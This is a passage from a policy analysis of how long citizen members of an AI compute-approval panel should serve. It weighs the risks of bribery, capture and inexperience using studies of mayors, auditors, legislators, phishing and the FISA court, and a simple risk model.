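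Short terms may also reduce effort. Argentina twice drew lots to decide which legislators would serve short terms and which longer ones, after elections that renewed a whole chamber. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* summarises the findings of the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi. In the lower house, members with four-year terms attended 12% more committee meetings than members with two-year terms and got nearly twice as many bills passed. The gap was no wider in the second year, when the short-term members had to seek re-election, so campaigning did not explain it.

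Dal Bó and Rossi think longer terms encouraged legislators to start projects that would take time to show results. A keyholder has fewer projects of that kind, since most of the work is deciding on requests as they arrive. Dal Bó and Rossi's study also measured effort, not honesty. Even so, a keyholder who expects to leave in a few weeks has little reason to learn about a developer's safety record, and may rely on the developer for that information.

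### Citizens who can never be reappointed

Elected officials often behave well because they want another term. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) measured this in Brazil, where mayors may serve at most two terms in a row. The federal government chose towns by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. First-term mayors, who could still run again, misused 27% less of it than second-term mayors. Second-term mayors misused about $55,000 more on average.

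In the study's model, a dishonest mayor behaves well in the first term only if *r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*). Here *r* is the corrupt gain on offer now, *μ* is the average gain the mayor could expect from a second term, *E* is the satisfaction of holding office, and *δ* discounts future benefits to their present value. If no second term is possible, the right-hand side is zero, so a dishonest mayor takes any gain on offer.

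A citizen keyholder who can never be reappointed has, from the first day, no second term to earn by behaving well. If the Brazilian result carried over fully, shortening the term would not solve this problem, because it would only bring in more people who lack that incentive.

The Brazilian evidence has since become less clear. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (2025), Dahis, Mattsson and Sales used a language model to read all 2,197 audits from 2003 to 2015. Overall, they found a smaller effect than Ferraz and Finan did, and it was statistically significant on only one of three measures of corruption. The effect was large in 2003–04, close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015.

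Prosecution probably explains part of this. Dahis and colleagues found that mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and that the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. When prosecution was likely, mayors who could run again and mayors who couldn't behaved similarly. Ferraz and Finan had found little difference between the two groups in towns with local media or a public prosecutor.

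In Italy, mayors who had reached the term limit did slightly better than others, attracting about 10% more bidders. But 46% of them went on to win another post in the same town, such as a council seat. In small towns, where moving up to a higher office was less likely, mayors at the limit did worse. These results fit the idea that officials behave well when they still want something voters can give them.

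Citizen keyholders would need a reason to behave other than elections. The Brazilian results suggest that a real chance of prosecution, together with outside review of the panel's decisions, might provide much of the restraint that elections place on mayors.

Keyholders might also be easier to protect from outside influence than mayors. Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that outsiders usually influence career officials by helping or harming their careers, which is hard to detect. People chosen by lot have no political career to protect, so outsiders must fall back on cash and threats, which are easier to police. This advantage is smaller if an AI company can offer a keyholder a job after service. Bagg proposes juries that would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one narrow question about possible corruption. He expects randomly chosen legislators who serve for years to form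 factions and start political careers. A keyholder with a three-year term would have a narrower job than a legislator but would serve far longer than one of Bagg's jurors.

### How other offices rotate people

Organisations that worry about familiarity often keep their people but move them to different work. Section 203 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires accounting firms to rotate the partners who audit listed companies. Hertzberg and colleagues mention that the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P began rotating their analysts under pressure from investors and regulators. A 1998 German government directive to rotate staff in posts prone to corruption prompted Abbink's experiment. Customs administrations move officers between offices at regular intervals, according to U4, a Norwegian centre for research on corruption.

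These arrangements break up a relationship while keeping the person's experience, and the person still has a career to lose. But Abbink points out that staff have to settle into new work after every move, and that people who handle a wider range of tasks need more training and probably higher pay.

A compute panel could copy the idea by rotating its members among developers. For example, 27 members serving three-year terms could form three panels of nine and swap developers every four months. No member would deal with the same developer for more than four months at a time, but members would still serve long enough to become good at the job. The public would have to train and pay three times as many people, and each developer would eventually meet all of them.

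### When one approval is enough

The argument about repeated payments assumes that the outsider needs repeated favours. A developer that wants to start one forbidden training run may need only one approval. It can pay six members once and have no further contact with them.

Such bribes do happen. Abbink gives the example of the Olympic Games, where bribery has influenced the choice of host city even though the city and the committee members have no further dealings after the vote. In his experiment, officials still made the corrupt choice in about one round in seven when partners changed every round. A developer can also reduce the problem of trust by paying only after the member signs. The member may believe the promise of payment, since each could expose the other.

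Hiding individual votes from the public would make it harder for the developer to check whether members it had paid voted as agreed. Auditors would still need to see the votes so that they could investigate dishonest members.

The length of the term matters less for preventing a one-time bribe than whether outsiders can predict who will hold the key that day. If nine names are public for two months, a developer knows whom to approach. If nine people are instead drawn from a pool of 100 on the day, as in an Athenian-style lottery, a developer that has bribed six of the 100 has about one chance in 14 million of all six being on the panel. It would need to bribe 61 people to have a better than even chance of controlling at least six seats.

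Approaching that many people would also increase the developer's risk of exposure. If each person had a 5% chance of reporting the offer, a developer that approached six would face a 26% chance of exposure, and one that approached 61 would face a 96% chance. A member who serves three years but rarely knows when they will be called could therefore be harder to exploit than one who serves two months on a published rota.

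The protection fails if the developer can keep asking for a new draw. With 30 of the 100 in its pay, it would control six seats in only about 2% of draws, but over 35 draws it would have a roughly even chance of doing so at least once. The rules could prevent this by counting a withdrawn request as a refusal and making the developer wait a year before trying again.

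## How long members take to learn, and whether newcomers are easier to mislead

A member drawn at short notice from a large pool is hard to bribe, but may know very little about the request under review. A developer that can't bribe such a member might still mislead one, for example by leaving an awkward test result out of a long briefing. Short terms and frequent draws could therefore reduce the risk of bribery but make the panel easier to mislead. Studies of auditors, state legislators and university staff give this worry some support, finding that people new to a job often do worse. But much of the gap seems to come from missing staff, missing training and the difficult cases that newcomers tend to get. A law can address these causes without lengthening terms.

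### What a new member has to learn

A keyholder has to know how the system works, what a normal request looks like and whom to believe.

The easiest thing to teach members is how the system works, including what a licence permits, what the inspectors measure, how many signatures make an approval valid and what happens to a cluster when its authorisation lapses. These facts are the same for every member, so the panel can write one course, test members on it and bar anyone who fails from voting. Frazier proposes a three-month briefing for a citizens' council, which seems ample for this part.

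Members learn what a normal request looks like by seeing examples. Suppose one honest request in twenty has an odd but harmless feature, such as a jump in power use while engineers test a cooling system. A member who has never seen this may refuse a good request, or may later accept "we're testing the cooling" as an excuse for something else. If requests arrive weekly, a member has a 93% chance of seeing the feature in the first year. If they arrive quarterly, the chance is 19% after one year and 46% after three.

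Reading past requests can replace much of that waiting. A newcomer who reads 60 of them before voting has a 95% chance of seeing the feature, about twice the chance of a member who has served for three years with one request per quarter. The first panel would have no past requests to read, so inspectors would need to invent practice cases for it.

It is harder to teach members whom to believe. They will depend on inspectors, the panel's own staff and the applicant's engineers, and they will learn in office who is reliable only if somebody checks what these people said. Suppose an adviser who favours the applicant gets one claim in five wrong. There is a 33% chance that a member will see no error in the first five checked claims, and an 11% chance of seeing none in the first ten. Many claims about a new model take months or years to check, so a member might leave before ten have been checked.

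An adviser could also tell the truth about small things for two years and then lie about an important request. The member who had known the adviser longest would then have the most reason to believe the lie.

### Secret oversight in the US Congress

Members of the US congressional intelligence committees oversee spy agencies whose work is technical and secret, so they can't easily learn about it from newspapers or ask outside experts whether an official's account makes sense. Keyholders who read a developer's trade secrets would have almost as little access to outside information and advice.

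In early 2004 both committees still limited how long members could serve. Senators could serve for eight years, and the Senate also tried to ensure that a third of the members in each two-year Congress were new. House members served in six-year cycles, according to Roll Call's *9/11 Panel Eyes Hill Oversight* (2004). The newspaper reported that several members of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, thought this rotation made it difficult to develop expertise.

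The Commission's final report, published that July, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended abolishing the term limits so that members could accumulate experience. It also recommended smaller committees, of perhaps seven or nine people, so that each member would feel more responsible. In October the Senate dropped the eight-year limit and the one-third rule, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026).

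The commissioners had studied a disaster closely, so their view deserves some weight, but they didn't test it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, objected that the commissioners had based the recommendations on their best judgement, without hearings or staff investigations, and that nobody had asked for opposing views. The House Intelligence Committee, looking back after 22 years, records the Senate's repeal but doesn't judge whether senators did better work afterwards. The committee's chapter on oversight attributes much of the remaining weakness to the split between the intelligence committees, which authorise programmes, and other committees, which decide what to fund.

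The effect of the repeal is also hard to measure. As well as ending the term limit, the resolution gave the Senate committee more authority, including hearings on nominees for senior intelligence posts, and created a subcommittee on oversight. Longer service would be only one of several possible causes of any later improvement in oversight.

Years are also a poor measure of experience in a part-time job. A senator who gave the committee five hours a week would work about 2,000 hours over eight years, roughly as many as a full-time keyholder would work in one year. The Commission's complaint about eight-year limits therefore doesn't show that a three-year term is too short for a full-time keyholder. It would be a stronger objection to a three-year term on a panel that met one evening a month.

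### Why new auditors look worse than they are

Auditors provide better evidence because their position is similar to a keyholder's. They check a company's accounts using information the company supplies, much as a keyholder would judge a request using the developer's figures. Thousands of companies also change auditors on known dates.

Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared companies cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a company, but no more likely when the auditor had been there for a long time. Carcello and Nagy took this as a warning that forcing companies to change auditors could make audits worse.

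However, Singer and Zhang (2018) point out in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* that troubled companies quarrel with their auditors and replace them more often. New auditors therefore get more than their share of troubled clients.

Comparing new auditors with long-serving ones can mislead if troubled companies change auditors more often. In an invented example, 50 sound companies change auditors every ten years and each has a 1% chance of fraud a year, while 50 troubled companies change every two years and each has a 5% chance. The auditor's experience doesn't affect either rate. At any time, all 50 troubled companies and about ten of the sound ones have an auditor in its first two years. About 4.3% of these 60 companies will commit fraud that year, compared with 1% of the other 40, which are all sound. Fraud is therefore about four times as common under new auditors,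 although their newness caused none of it.

Real data on auditors contain this kind of bias. In *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) found that companies that went on to keep their auditors for a long time already differed from the others at the start, before length of service could have had any effect. When they followed the same company and auditor from year to year, they found no evidence that audit quality changed.

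Beginners may still do worse, but apparently not for long. *Audit firm tenure, non-audit services and internal assessments of audit quality*, by Bell, Causholli and Knechel, uses one large accounting firm's reviews of its own work, which can expose a poor audit even if nobody ever discovers a fraud. First-year audits got lower marks, and quality improved soon afterwards. Quality declined again in very long relationships, but only for privately held clients.

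### When a fresh look helps

People who have done a job for years may stop looking closely, or may have approved the thing they now need to question. Singer and Zhang tested this in auditors by measuring how many annual reports in a row contained an error before the company corrected it. They counted an auditor's years of service only up to the year the error began, so that a late discovery couldn't make the service look longer.

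Singer and Zhang found that errors lasted about 9% less time under auditors with short service than under those with medium service, and about 6% longer under those with long service than under those with medium service. During an auditor's first ten years with a company, each year of service made an error last about 2% longer. They found no further effect after ten years.

They also studied the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were in order. Among companies whose accounting errors had begun in 2000 or 2001, former Andersen clients corrected them sooner than similar companies that had kept the same auditor.

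This is good evidence that a newcomer can catch errors that someone long in the role has missed, but it has two weaknesses. The comparison includes only companies that eventually corrected their accounts, so it leaves out errors that nobody found. The new auditors were also taking over clients from a firm that had just collapsed in a scandal, which gave them strong reason to search hard. A new keyholder who takes over from a respected predecessor wouldn't have the same reason.

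The effect is also small over the length of a likely term. At 2% a year, an auditor in their third year would let an error run about 4% longer than one in their first. Complacency can set in faster, as it did among the Argentine loan officers, but moving members between developers would guard against that.

In auditing, researchers can also test separately what happens when the person changes but the organisation stays. US rules require the lead partner to leave a client after five years. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential records from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner. They compared each client with itself over time, which removes most of the problem of troubled companies.

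On average, new partners did neither better nor worse than old ones. The tests were sensitive enough to detect a yearly drift of 0.07% of a company's total assets in accruals, the accounting entries that managers can most easily bend. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to their accounts in the two years after a change of partner. That could mean new partners were catching their predecessors' mistakes, but Gipper and colleagues found little other sign that changing partners helped.

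New audit partners seem to have made up for knowing less about a client by working more. Audit hours jumped in a partner's first year with a client and then fell steadily, and the jump was largest for the least experienced partners. Fees dropped that year, so the accounting firm absorbed the cost of the extra hours. The jump didn't appear at large and complex clients, where new partners often shadowed the old ones beforehand.

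Changing the whole accounting firm caused more trouble. In the 431 cases where this happened, the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the first year's audit. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the new firm didn't know the client and had to set up its procedures from scratch, although they acknowledge that companies in difficulty may be more likely to switch. When only the partner changes, the new partner inherits a team, a method and a set of files. A new keyholder would benefit from inheriting the same things, but if the panel kept poor records, each newcomer would be in much the same position as a new firm.

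This comparison is limited because a new audit partner is already an experienced accountant, but does not know the client. The study shows that experts can take over unfamiliar work safely if someone pays for the extra hours. A randomly chosen citizen would have to learn both how to read an inspector's report and what this developer's reports usually contain.

### Who does the newcomer's homework

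State legislators are closer to citizens in this respect, because many work part-time with little help. In the United States, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican legislators together to write "model bills", which legislators can introduce in their states. Companies pay between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators pay $50.

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) matched an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995 to the bills sponsored by 1,236 legislators in ten states. Slightly more than half had sponsored at least one model bill. ALEC was the source of about 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators who led no committee, compared with 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. These estimates adjust for party, ideology and differences between states.

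Committee leaders have more staff and more reason to master a subject. Other members relied on whatever help they could find. One Oregon legislator who praised ALEC as a resource had only two staff members, his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week. In the early 1990s ALEC claimed to answer between 100 and 200 research requests a month, often within hours. ALEC, which is funded by companies, also runs orientation sessions for newly elected members, who will regulate those companies.

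The study doesn't measure years in office. Hertel-Fernandez calls legislators without leadership posts "junior", but a leadership post combines seniority, staff, subject knowledge and whatever qualities led colleagues to choose that person. A newcomer with a good research office might have copied as little as a veteran chair.

Legislators may also copy a bill because they agree with it, without being fooled. For the most conservative legislators, having no leadership post raised the predicted share of ALEC bills from 10% to 35%, while for the most liberal it made no detectable difference. The estimate of how the effect varied with ideology was small compared with its margin of error, so the contrast may be weaker than it looks. Many conservatives presumably liked the bills and were glad someone else had drafted them. But Patrick Hope, a progressive legislator in Virginia, said "We don't know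 what we don't know" in describing allies who had sponsored ALEC bills after hearing only one side.

*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, a larger study with similar findings, compares the wording of nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. Business proposals turned up more often in legislatures with few staff, short sessions and part-time members. They made up less than 1% of all bills introduced, compared with the 15% that the average legislator sponsored in the 1995 data. Estimates of the problem's size therefore depend heavily on how researchers count.

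For a compute panel, this suggests that members' resources could matter more than how long they serve. A citizen with two researchers and a week to read would be harder to steer than a member with ten years' experience but neither of those. Bagg warns that on complex tasks, shorter terms make people more dependent on whoever briefs them, and the danger is greatest if the applicant does the briefing.

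AI could make that kind of help much more tempting. A developer could offer members a free assistant that explains any technical term in seconds and is almost always accurate. The panel would be wise to supply its own assistant, built by a company with no request before it, and to ban such gifts as it would ban gifts of money.

### Strangers who ask for the key

Outsiders can also deceive a keyholder without any technical argument, by pretending to be someone else, which is called phishing when done by email. An attacker might pose as the panel's secretary and ask a new member to "confirm" a password, and the member may not know how the secretary normally writes.

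*Spear Phishing in Organisations Explained* (Bullee, Montoya Morales and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands emailed 593 of their fellow employees to ask for personal details. Of those who received a general version, 19% replied with the details. Adding the recipient's name raised this to 29%.

University of Twente staff with less than four years of service were more likely to fall for a researcher's test attack, according to the university's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). Age had no effect once Bullee and colleagues accounted for years of service. But Bullee's own summary, CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, describes young employees with only a few years of service as the most vulnerable, so age and length of service may interact.

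Researchers can't randomly assign how long people have worked somewhere, so this comparison has the same kind of weakness as the early audit studies. New staff may do different jobs and get more messages from colleagues they have never met. Careless people may also leave sooner, which would make the remaining veterans look as if they had learned caution.

Two other experiments in the same project are even closer to a keyholder's work. In one, a stranger walked into offices and asked employees for their keys. 59% handed them over, and many also gave up the keys to their homes and cars. In the other, a caller persuaded 40% of another group to install software that could have been malicious. Bullee reports an effect of length of service only for the email, so long-serving staff who had spotted a false message were apparently no better than newer colleagues at refusing a plausible stranger in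 person.

Almost nobody expected to behave like this. In a survey beforehand, only 3% said they would give a stranger their key, and none said they would install the software.

Training helped a good deal. Among people who had received information about such tricks, 37% handed over their keys and 17% installed the software, compared with 59% and 40% of those who hadn't. A 6-of-9 threshold would magnify the difference, as it does with bribery. If nine people each gave in independently at the untrained rate for keys, an impostor would collect at least six keys 46% of the time, compared with 7% at the trained rate. Both figures are too high, because real keyholders would surely guard a compute key more carefully than an office key, and an alarm raised by one would warn the others.

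The protection disappeared when more time passed between the training and the attack. A member in their third year who trained only on arrival may therefore be as vulnerable as an untrained newcomer. Bullee recommends regular training with new material each time, because repeating the same message can be ineffective or even harmful.

Personal details made the false email work better, and long-serving members reveal more of them. After three years, a developer would know which arguments had won a member's vote and which questions that member always asked, and could have an AI model write a briefing tailored to that member. The developer would know much less about someone who had voted only twice. Keeping members' questions confidential, as well as their votes, would reduce this disadvantage of long service.

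### When knowledge goes out of date

Long service is less useful when the field changes quickly. A member might learn in the first year how much computing a dangerous training run needs, and find by the third that developers can get the same result with less. Workarounds such as enlarging a model after training could also make a member's old idea of what counts as a "small" request seriously wrong.

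To see how this affects the choice of term, suppose a member learns at a steady rate while half of what they know goes out of date every *h* years. After *t* years, the member's useful knowledge is a fraction 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its upper limit.

| Time for half of knowledge to go out of date | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 2 years | 29% | 65% | 88% |
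| 5 years | 13% | 34% | 56% |

If knowledge lasts only a year, a member gains almost nothing by staying beyond three years. If it lasts five, a member who leaves after three years is only a third of the way to the maximum they could reach. That maximum is lower when knowledge dates faster. With the same effort, a member whose knowledge lasts one year can never hold more than a fifth of what they could hold if it lasted five. Rapid change therefore makes veterans and newcomers more alike, partly because both depend more on advisers.

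Some of a keyholder's knowledge would go out of date faster than the rest. The approval procedure might stay the same for a decade, while knowledge of a particular engineer's honesty is useful until that engineer changes jobs. A keyholder's sense of what a normal request looks like probably goes out of date fastest, and a confident veteran with an outdated sense of this could be more dangerous than a newcomer who knows to ask. Case files go out of date too, so 60 requests collected over five years would partly teach a newcomer about methods that developers no longer use. The panel should replace old practice cases every year and give long-serving members the same refresher course as new ones.

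### How much is due to time served

For routine renewals, inexperience probably explains only a small part of newcomers' weakness, mainly during the first year. The audit studies that best accounted for troubled clients found no lasting gap between new and experienced people. Lack of staff explains the legislators' weakness at least as plausibly as lack of years in office. In the Twente experiments, training helped substantially even in tests where length of service showed no effect. A newcomer who has passed a course, read recent files and can call on independent researchers should be able to handle this work within a few months.

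The answer is less certain for unusual requests. None of these studies tested ordinary citizens on a rare technical decision with an expert trying to mislead them, and a course is a weak substitute for having seen a persuasive adviser turn out to be wrong. But staying longer might not provide that experience either. If such requests come once every two years and their results take another two to appear, a member who serves six years would learn the outcomes of only about two requests. Members would get more practice from rehearsals in which one expert deliberately misleads them and another reveals the deception the same afternoon.

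The case for terms much longer than three years is therefore weak if the panel has good staff, but fairly strong if it doesn't. Those staff would stay while the members came and went, so they would be the obvious people for a developer to befriend. A law that relied on them to make short terms workable would have to require at least as much oversight of them as of the keyholders.

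## Choosing the length of the term

The best length for a term depends on how quickly members learn the job and how quickly outsiders win them over. Political theorists who want citizens chosen by lot to make or check laws have proposed terms ranging from a day or two to five years. Much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks they have in mind.

### From two days to five years

Gastil and Wright (2018) propose the longest terms in *Legislature by Lot*. They would fill one of a legislature's two chambers by lottery. Members would serve either five years, with about a fifth leaving each year, or two years with the option of a second term. They would have a lot to learn, because they would deal with every subject a legislature handles.

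In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) imagines replacing the US Congress with thirty chambers, each covering one subject, such as energy or immigration, so that each member has less to learn. A chamber would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 leaving every year. It would hold two sessions a year, each beginning with expert testimony, so a member would go through the whole process six times. Because three years is a long time to resist lobbyists, Guerrero would pay members around $500,000 a year. They would forfeit the salary if they had forbidden contact with interested parties or took benefits from them before or after serving. His 2024 book proposes twenty chambers of 450 but keeps the three-year term, according to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*.

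Owen and Smith think terms like these leave members exposed for too long. They know of no lottery-chosen body that held significant public power without regular rotation. Gastil and Wright's plan would let sitting members keep their favourite committee seats, and Owen and Smith expect lobbyists to concentrate on the few people who hold the important ones.

One proposal would keep a pool of 6,000 citizens and replace it every one to two years. The whole pool would meet only for training. When bills needed review, a lottery would call up some members and divide them into assemblies of 150 to 300, and a second lottery would assign the bills to assemblies. The longest citizens' assemblies on complex constitutional questions have needed no more than 25 days of meetings, so a member's active service would be short. Anyone who served in one session would sit out the next.

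newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* separates the people who study a bill from the people who vote on it. Review panels serve for a year or more, hold hearings and amend the text. A jury then meets for a day or two, listens to arguments for and against, and votes by secret ballot without any discussion. Lobbyists would have very little time to reach the jurors, but they could still work on the review panel, which decides what the jury gets to vote on.

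One common argument for short terms doesn't apply to a compute panel. Supporters of sortition like rapid turnover partly because it gives more citizens a turn in government. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, reports Guerrero's estimate that a person would have roughly a 12% chance of serving in their lifetime. A panel of nine would seat only 90 people in a decade, even with one-year terms.

The length of the term affects who agrees to serve. Someone who runs a small shop or looks after a parent can perhaps leave for two weeks, but rarely for three years, even for a very good salary. A government can reasonably make people serve for a few weeks, as it does with jury duty, and Bagg would require this of his oversight jurors so that they aren't all volunteers. Volunteers would be a particular problem on a compute panel, because the people keenest to accept a three-year seat would probably include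 AI enthusiasts, committed opponents of AI, and people hoping to work in the industry afterwards.

### When a question is narrow enough

Bagg's warning that short terms leave members dependent on whoever briefs them applies to complex tasks. He thinks short terms are safe when the question is narrow, but he doesn't count every yes-or-no question as narrow. He argues that a chamber that only approves or rejects other people's bills still has a hard job, because judging a law requires knowing how it fits with many others.

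An oversight jury would apply a standard written in advance to a single decision. For example, it might decide whether officials favoured a company when awarding a contract. Advocates for the two sides would present most of the evidence. Because they would be openly partisan, jurors would rely less on an organiser who only appeared neutral. Bagg estimates that people could become competent at this in days, while lawmaking would take years of training.

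The question "Is this training run safe enough?" fails Bagg's test because the answer depends on how much risk the public should accept and on what people might do with the model a year later. "Did the model pass every test in the regulations, and did inspectors watch the tests?" comes much closer. A legislature can therefore make short terms safer by writing detailed standards, but someone has to keep those standards up to date, and a developer would have good reason to lobby that person. Bagg would leave most work of this kind to elected and appointed officials.

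A developer will always send someone to argue for its request before a case-by-case jury, but often nobody will have the money or the access to the developer's secrets needed to argue against it. A law that relied on such juries would also have to fund an opposing advocate with full access to the file.

### Seven years of membership, one week on duty

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a similar problem, because only the government appears in most of its cases. The court decides whether the government may use secret surveillance and searches to gather foreign intelligence. Like a keyholder, it repeatedly receives technical, confidential requests from the same powerful applicant.

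The court has eleven experienced federal judges, who serve part-time for at most seven years. The statute does not allow a second appointment, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 1803*. One judge is on duty each week and handles most of what comes in. If the judges share the weeks equally, each is on duty for just under five weeks a year, or about 33 weeks over seven years.

The government must normally submit a draft request at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Court staff don't reveal which judge will be on duty until the close of business on the preceding Friday, when the drafts are already in, so the government can't wait for a judge it likes. Requests to extend surveillance of the same target often go to a different judge. Cases too complicated for one week are handled outside the rota.

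A keyholder's term could likewise set both how long the person belongs to the panel and how long they decide requests at a stretch. The judges belong for years, which lets them gain experience, but a government lawyer can't count on getting a particular judge for a given case. Over seven years, though, the lawyers presumably get to know all eleven judges.

The court does push back on applications. In 2023–2024 it received 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It denied 29 of the orders at least in part and substantially modified another 135, together about a quarter of the total. These figures are little help in judging whether seven years is the right length, though, because the court has other protections. Staff lawyers write an analysis of each ordinary application for the duty judge, and the court can call on outside experts who have passed security checks.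 The judges were also experienced before they joined, and they have permanent jobs on other courts.

A citizen has neither that experience nor that security. A citizen who needed 26 weeks of practice to become good at the work would take five and a half years to get it on an eleven-person rota. Short turns of duty would suit citizens only if they could learn most of the job before their first turn, or if the staff supplied the knowledge they lacked.

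### One-year terms that can last longer

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has an oversight trust with much shorter terms. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust chooses four of the seven directors and can block some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

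*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), quotes a company statement that the trustees serve one-year terms. But two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, served for more than a year before Anthropic announced that their terms had ended. The one-year term is therefore more like an annual review than a limit on service. Outsiders can't check whether total service is limited, because the trust agreement isn't public.

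The existing trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new ones in consultation with the company. If keyholders decided on each other's renewals in a similar way, a majority could remove an awkward colleague when any one-year term ended, without giving a reason. If renewals were routine, a one-year renewable term would also give outsiders as much time to build a relationship with a keyholder as a long term would. The trust is only a loose comparison, since its members are specialists who choose directors and don't approve individual computing jobs.

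### A model of the trade-off

These examples don't show how to weigh capture against inexperience, but a simple model can compare the two by expressing both as the chance that a member wrongly approves a dangerous request. The model's numbers are invented. The studies of mayors, loan officers and auditors suggest the direction of each effect, but none measured it in an office like this one.

Suppose members arrive at evenly spaced dates, so that a request finds each of them at a random point in a term of *T* years. For the first *L* years a member is still learning, and an expert can mislead them with probability *m*. After that, the probability drops to *q*. The learning period takes up a fraction *L*/*T* of the term, so the average chance of being misled is

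(*L*/*T*)*m* + (1 − *L*/*T*)*q* = *q* + (*L*/*T*)(*m* − *q*).

Now suppose that outsiders capture a fraction *λ* of members each year, and that a captured member stays captured and approves whatever the outsider wants. After *t* years they will have captured about *λt* of the members who started together. This share rises steadily from zero to *λT* over the term, so its average is *λT*/2. Adding the two risks gives the chance that an average member wrongly approves:

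*q* + *λT*/2 + (*L*/*T*)(*m* − *q*).

Making the term slightly longer raises the capture risk at a rate of *λ*/2 per year and lowers the inexperience risk at a rate of *L*(*m* − *q*)/*T*². The total is lowest when these rates are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*L*(*m* − *q*)/*λ*).

Suppose outsiders capture 5% of members a year (*λ* = 0.05), learning takes six months (*L* = 0.5), and an expert can mislead 30% of newcomers (*m* = 0.3) but only 5% of experienced members (*q* = 0.05). The best term is then about 2.2 years. The table shows the risk at other lengths, and how it changes if capture is four times as fast or if training before the term cuts the learning period to about five weeks.

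| Term | Starting numbers | Faster capture (*λ* = 0.2) | Earlier training (*L* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31% | 35% | 11% |
| 1 year | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 years | 16% | 31% | 11% |
| 3 years | 17% | 39% | 13% |
| 5 years | 20% | 58% | 18% |
| Best term | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

With the starting numbers, terms of one year and five years are equally risky, for opposite reasons. Any term from about a year and a half to nearly three and a half years keeps the risk within one percentage point of the lowest, so legislators needn't spend long choosing between two years and three.

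The square root also makes the best term less sensitive to bad guesses. If capture is really four times as fast as the rule-writers thought, the best term is only half as long as they calculated.

Training matters more than the exact length. With the starting numbers, moving from a one-year term to the best term lowers the risk from 20% to 16%. Keeping the one-year term and training people beforehand lowers it to 10%.

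### Where the model fails

The formula does not work for terms shorter than the learning period. With the starting numbers, it gives a risk of about 135% for a five-week term, which is impossible. Someone who serves for five weeks is a newcomer throughout, so their risk is about 30%.

It also exaggerates the risk when capture is fast and terms are long, because it counts some members as both captured and misled and some as captured twice. A more exact calculation lowers the 58% in the table to 42%. With the starting numbers, the correction only moves the best term from 2.2 years to about 2.4.

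The risk of capture may be low in the first year and then climb as friendships form. If the yearly rate rose in a straight line from zero, but outsiders still captured 15% of members by the end of the third year, as in the steady version, the best term would still be about 2.2 years. A one-time bribe adds the same risk at every term length, so changing the term would not reduce it.

Members may also behave worse just before they leave, as the Indian loan officers did. If the last three months of a term added 20 percentage points of risk, the best term would lengthen to about 2.6 years, because longer terms mean fewer departures.

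The model describes one member, but a dangerous request needs approval from several. If each member of a 6-of-9 panel has a 16% risk of wrongly approving a dangerous request, and members err independently, the panel will approve about one in 1,000 such requests. At 20%, it will approve about one in 330, so a small change in each member's risk can matter a good deal to the panel. But a clever briefing that misleads one member will probably mislead others too, and then both rates are far too low.

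The formula also assumes that requests arrive at random, but the developer chooses when to apply. A developer that watches the panel can wait until several experienced members have left, or until someone it has been cultivating is on duty. The model leaves out wrongful refusals too, such as when a company pays keyholders to block a rival.

### What turnover costs

Frequent replacement is expensive. Filling nine seats for ten years takes about 90 people if terms last one year and 30 if they last three. If each newcomer trains for three months before taking over, one-year terms require 22.5 person-years of paid training and three-year terms require 7.5. Each replacement also requires a background check and the transfer of a key.

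The formula can include this. Let *K* be the cost of one replacement, expressed as the extra risk that rule-writers would accept in one seat for one year to avoid it. The best term becomes

*T* = √(2(*L*(*m* − *q*) + *K*)/*λ*).

If they would accept five extra percentage points, *K* is 0.05, and the best term for members who trained beforehand rises from 1.0 year to about 1.7 years. The shortest terms look attractive in the table partly because the table leaves out the burden of training.

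A pool has a similar drawback. Suppose the panel kept 100 trained citizens, replaced them every two years, and drew nine for each unusual request. If one such request arrived every two years, the government would train 500 people in a decade to fill 45 places. More than nine in ten would never vote, and many would stop taking the training seriously.

The pool could also handle the routine renewals, which would not require training more people. With nine people on duty each week, a member of a 100-person pool would serve just under five weeks a year, about as much as a judge on the surveillance court. Members would then know what ordinary requests look like before they saw an unusual one.

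### Matching the term to the work

A term of about a year suits routine renewals, or somewhat longer if replacing keyholders is costly. A pool of keyholders who take turns could do the same work, with each member staying in the pool for one to two years.

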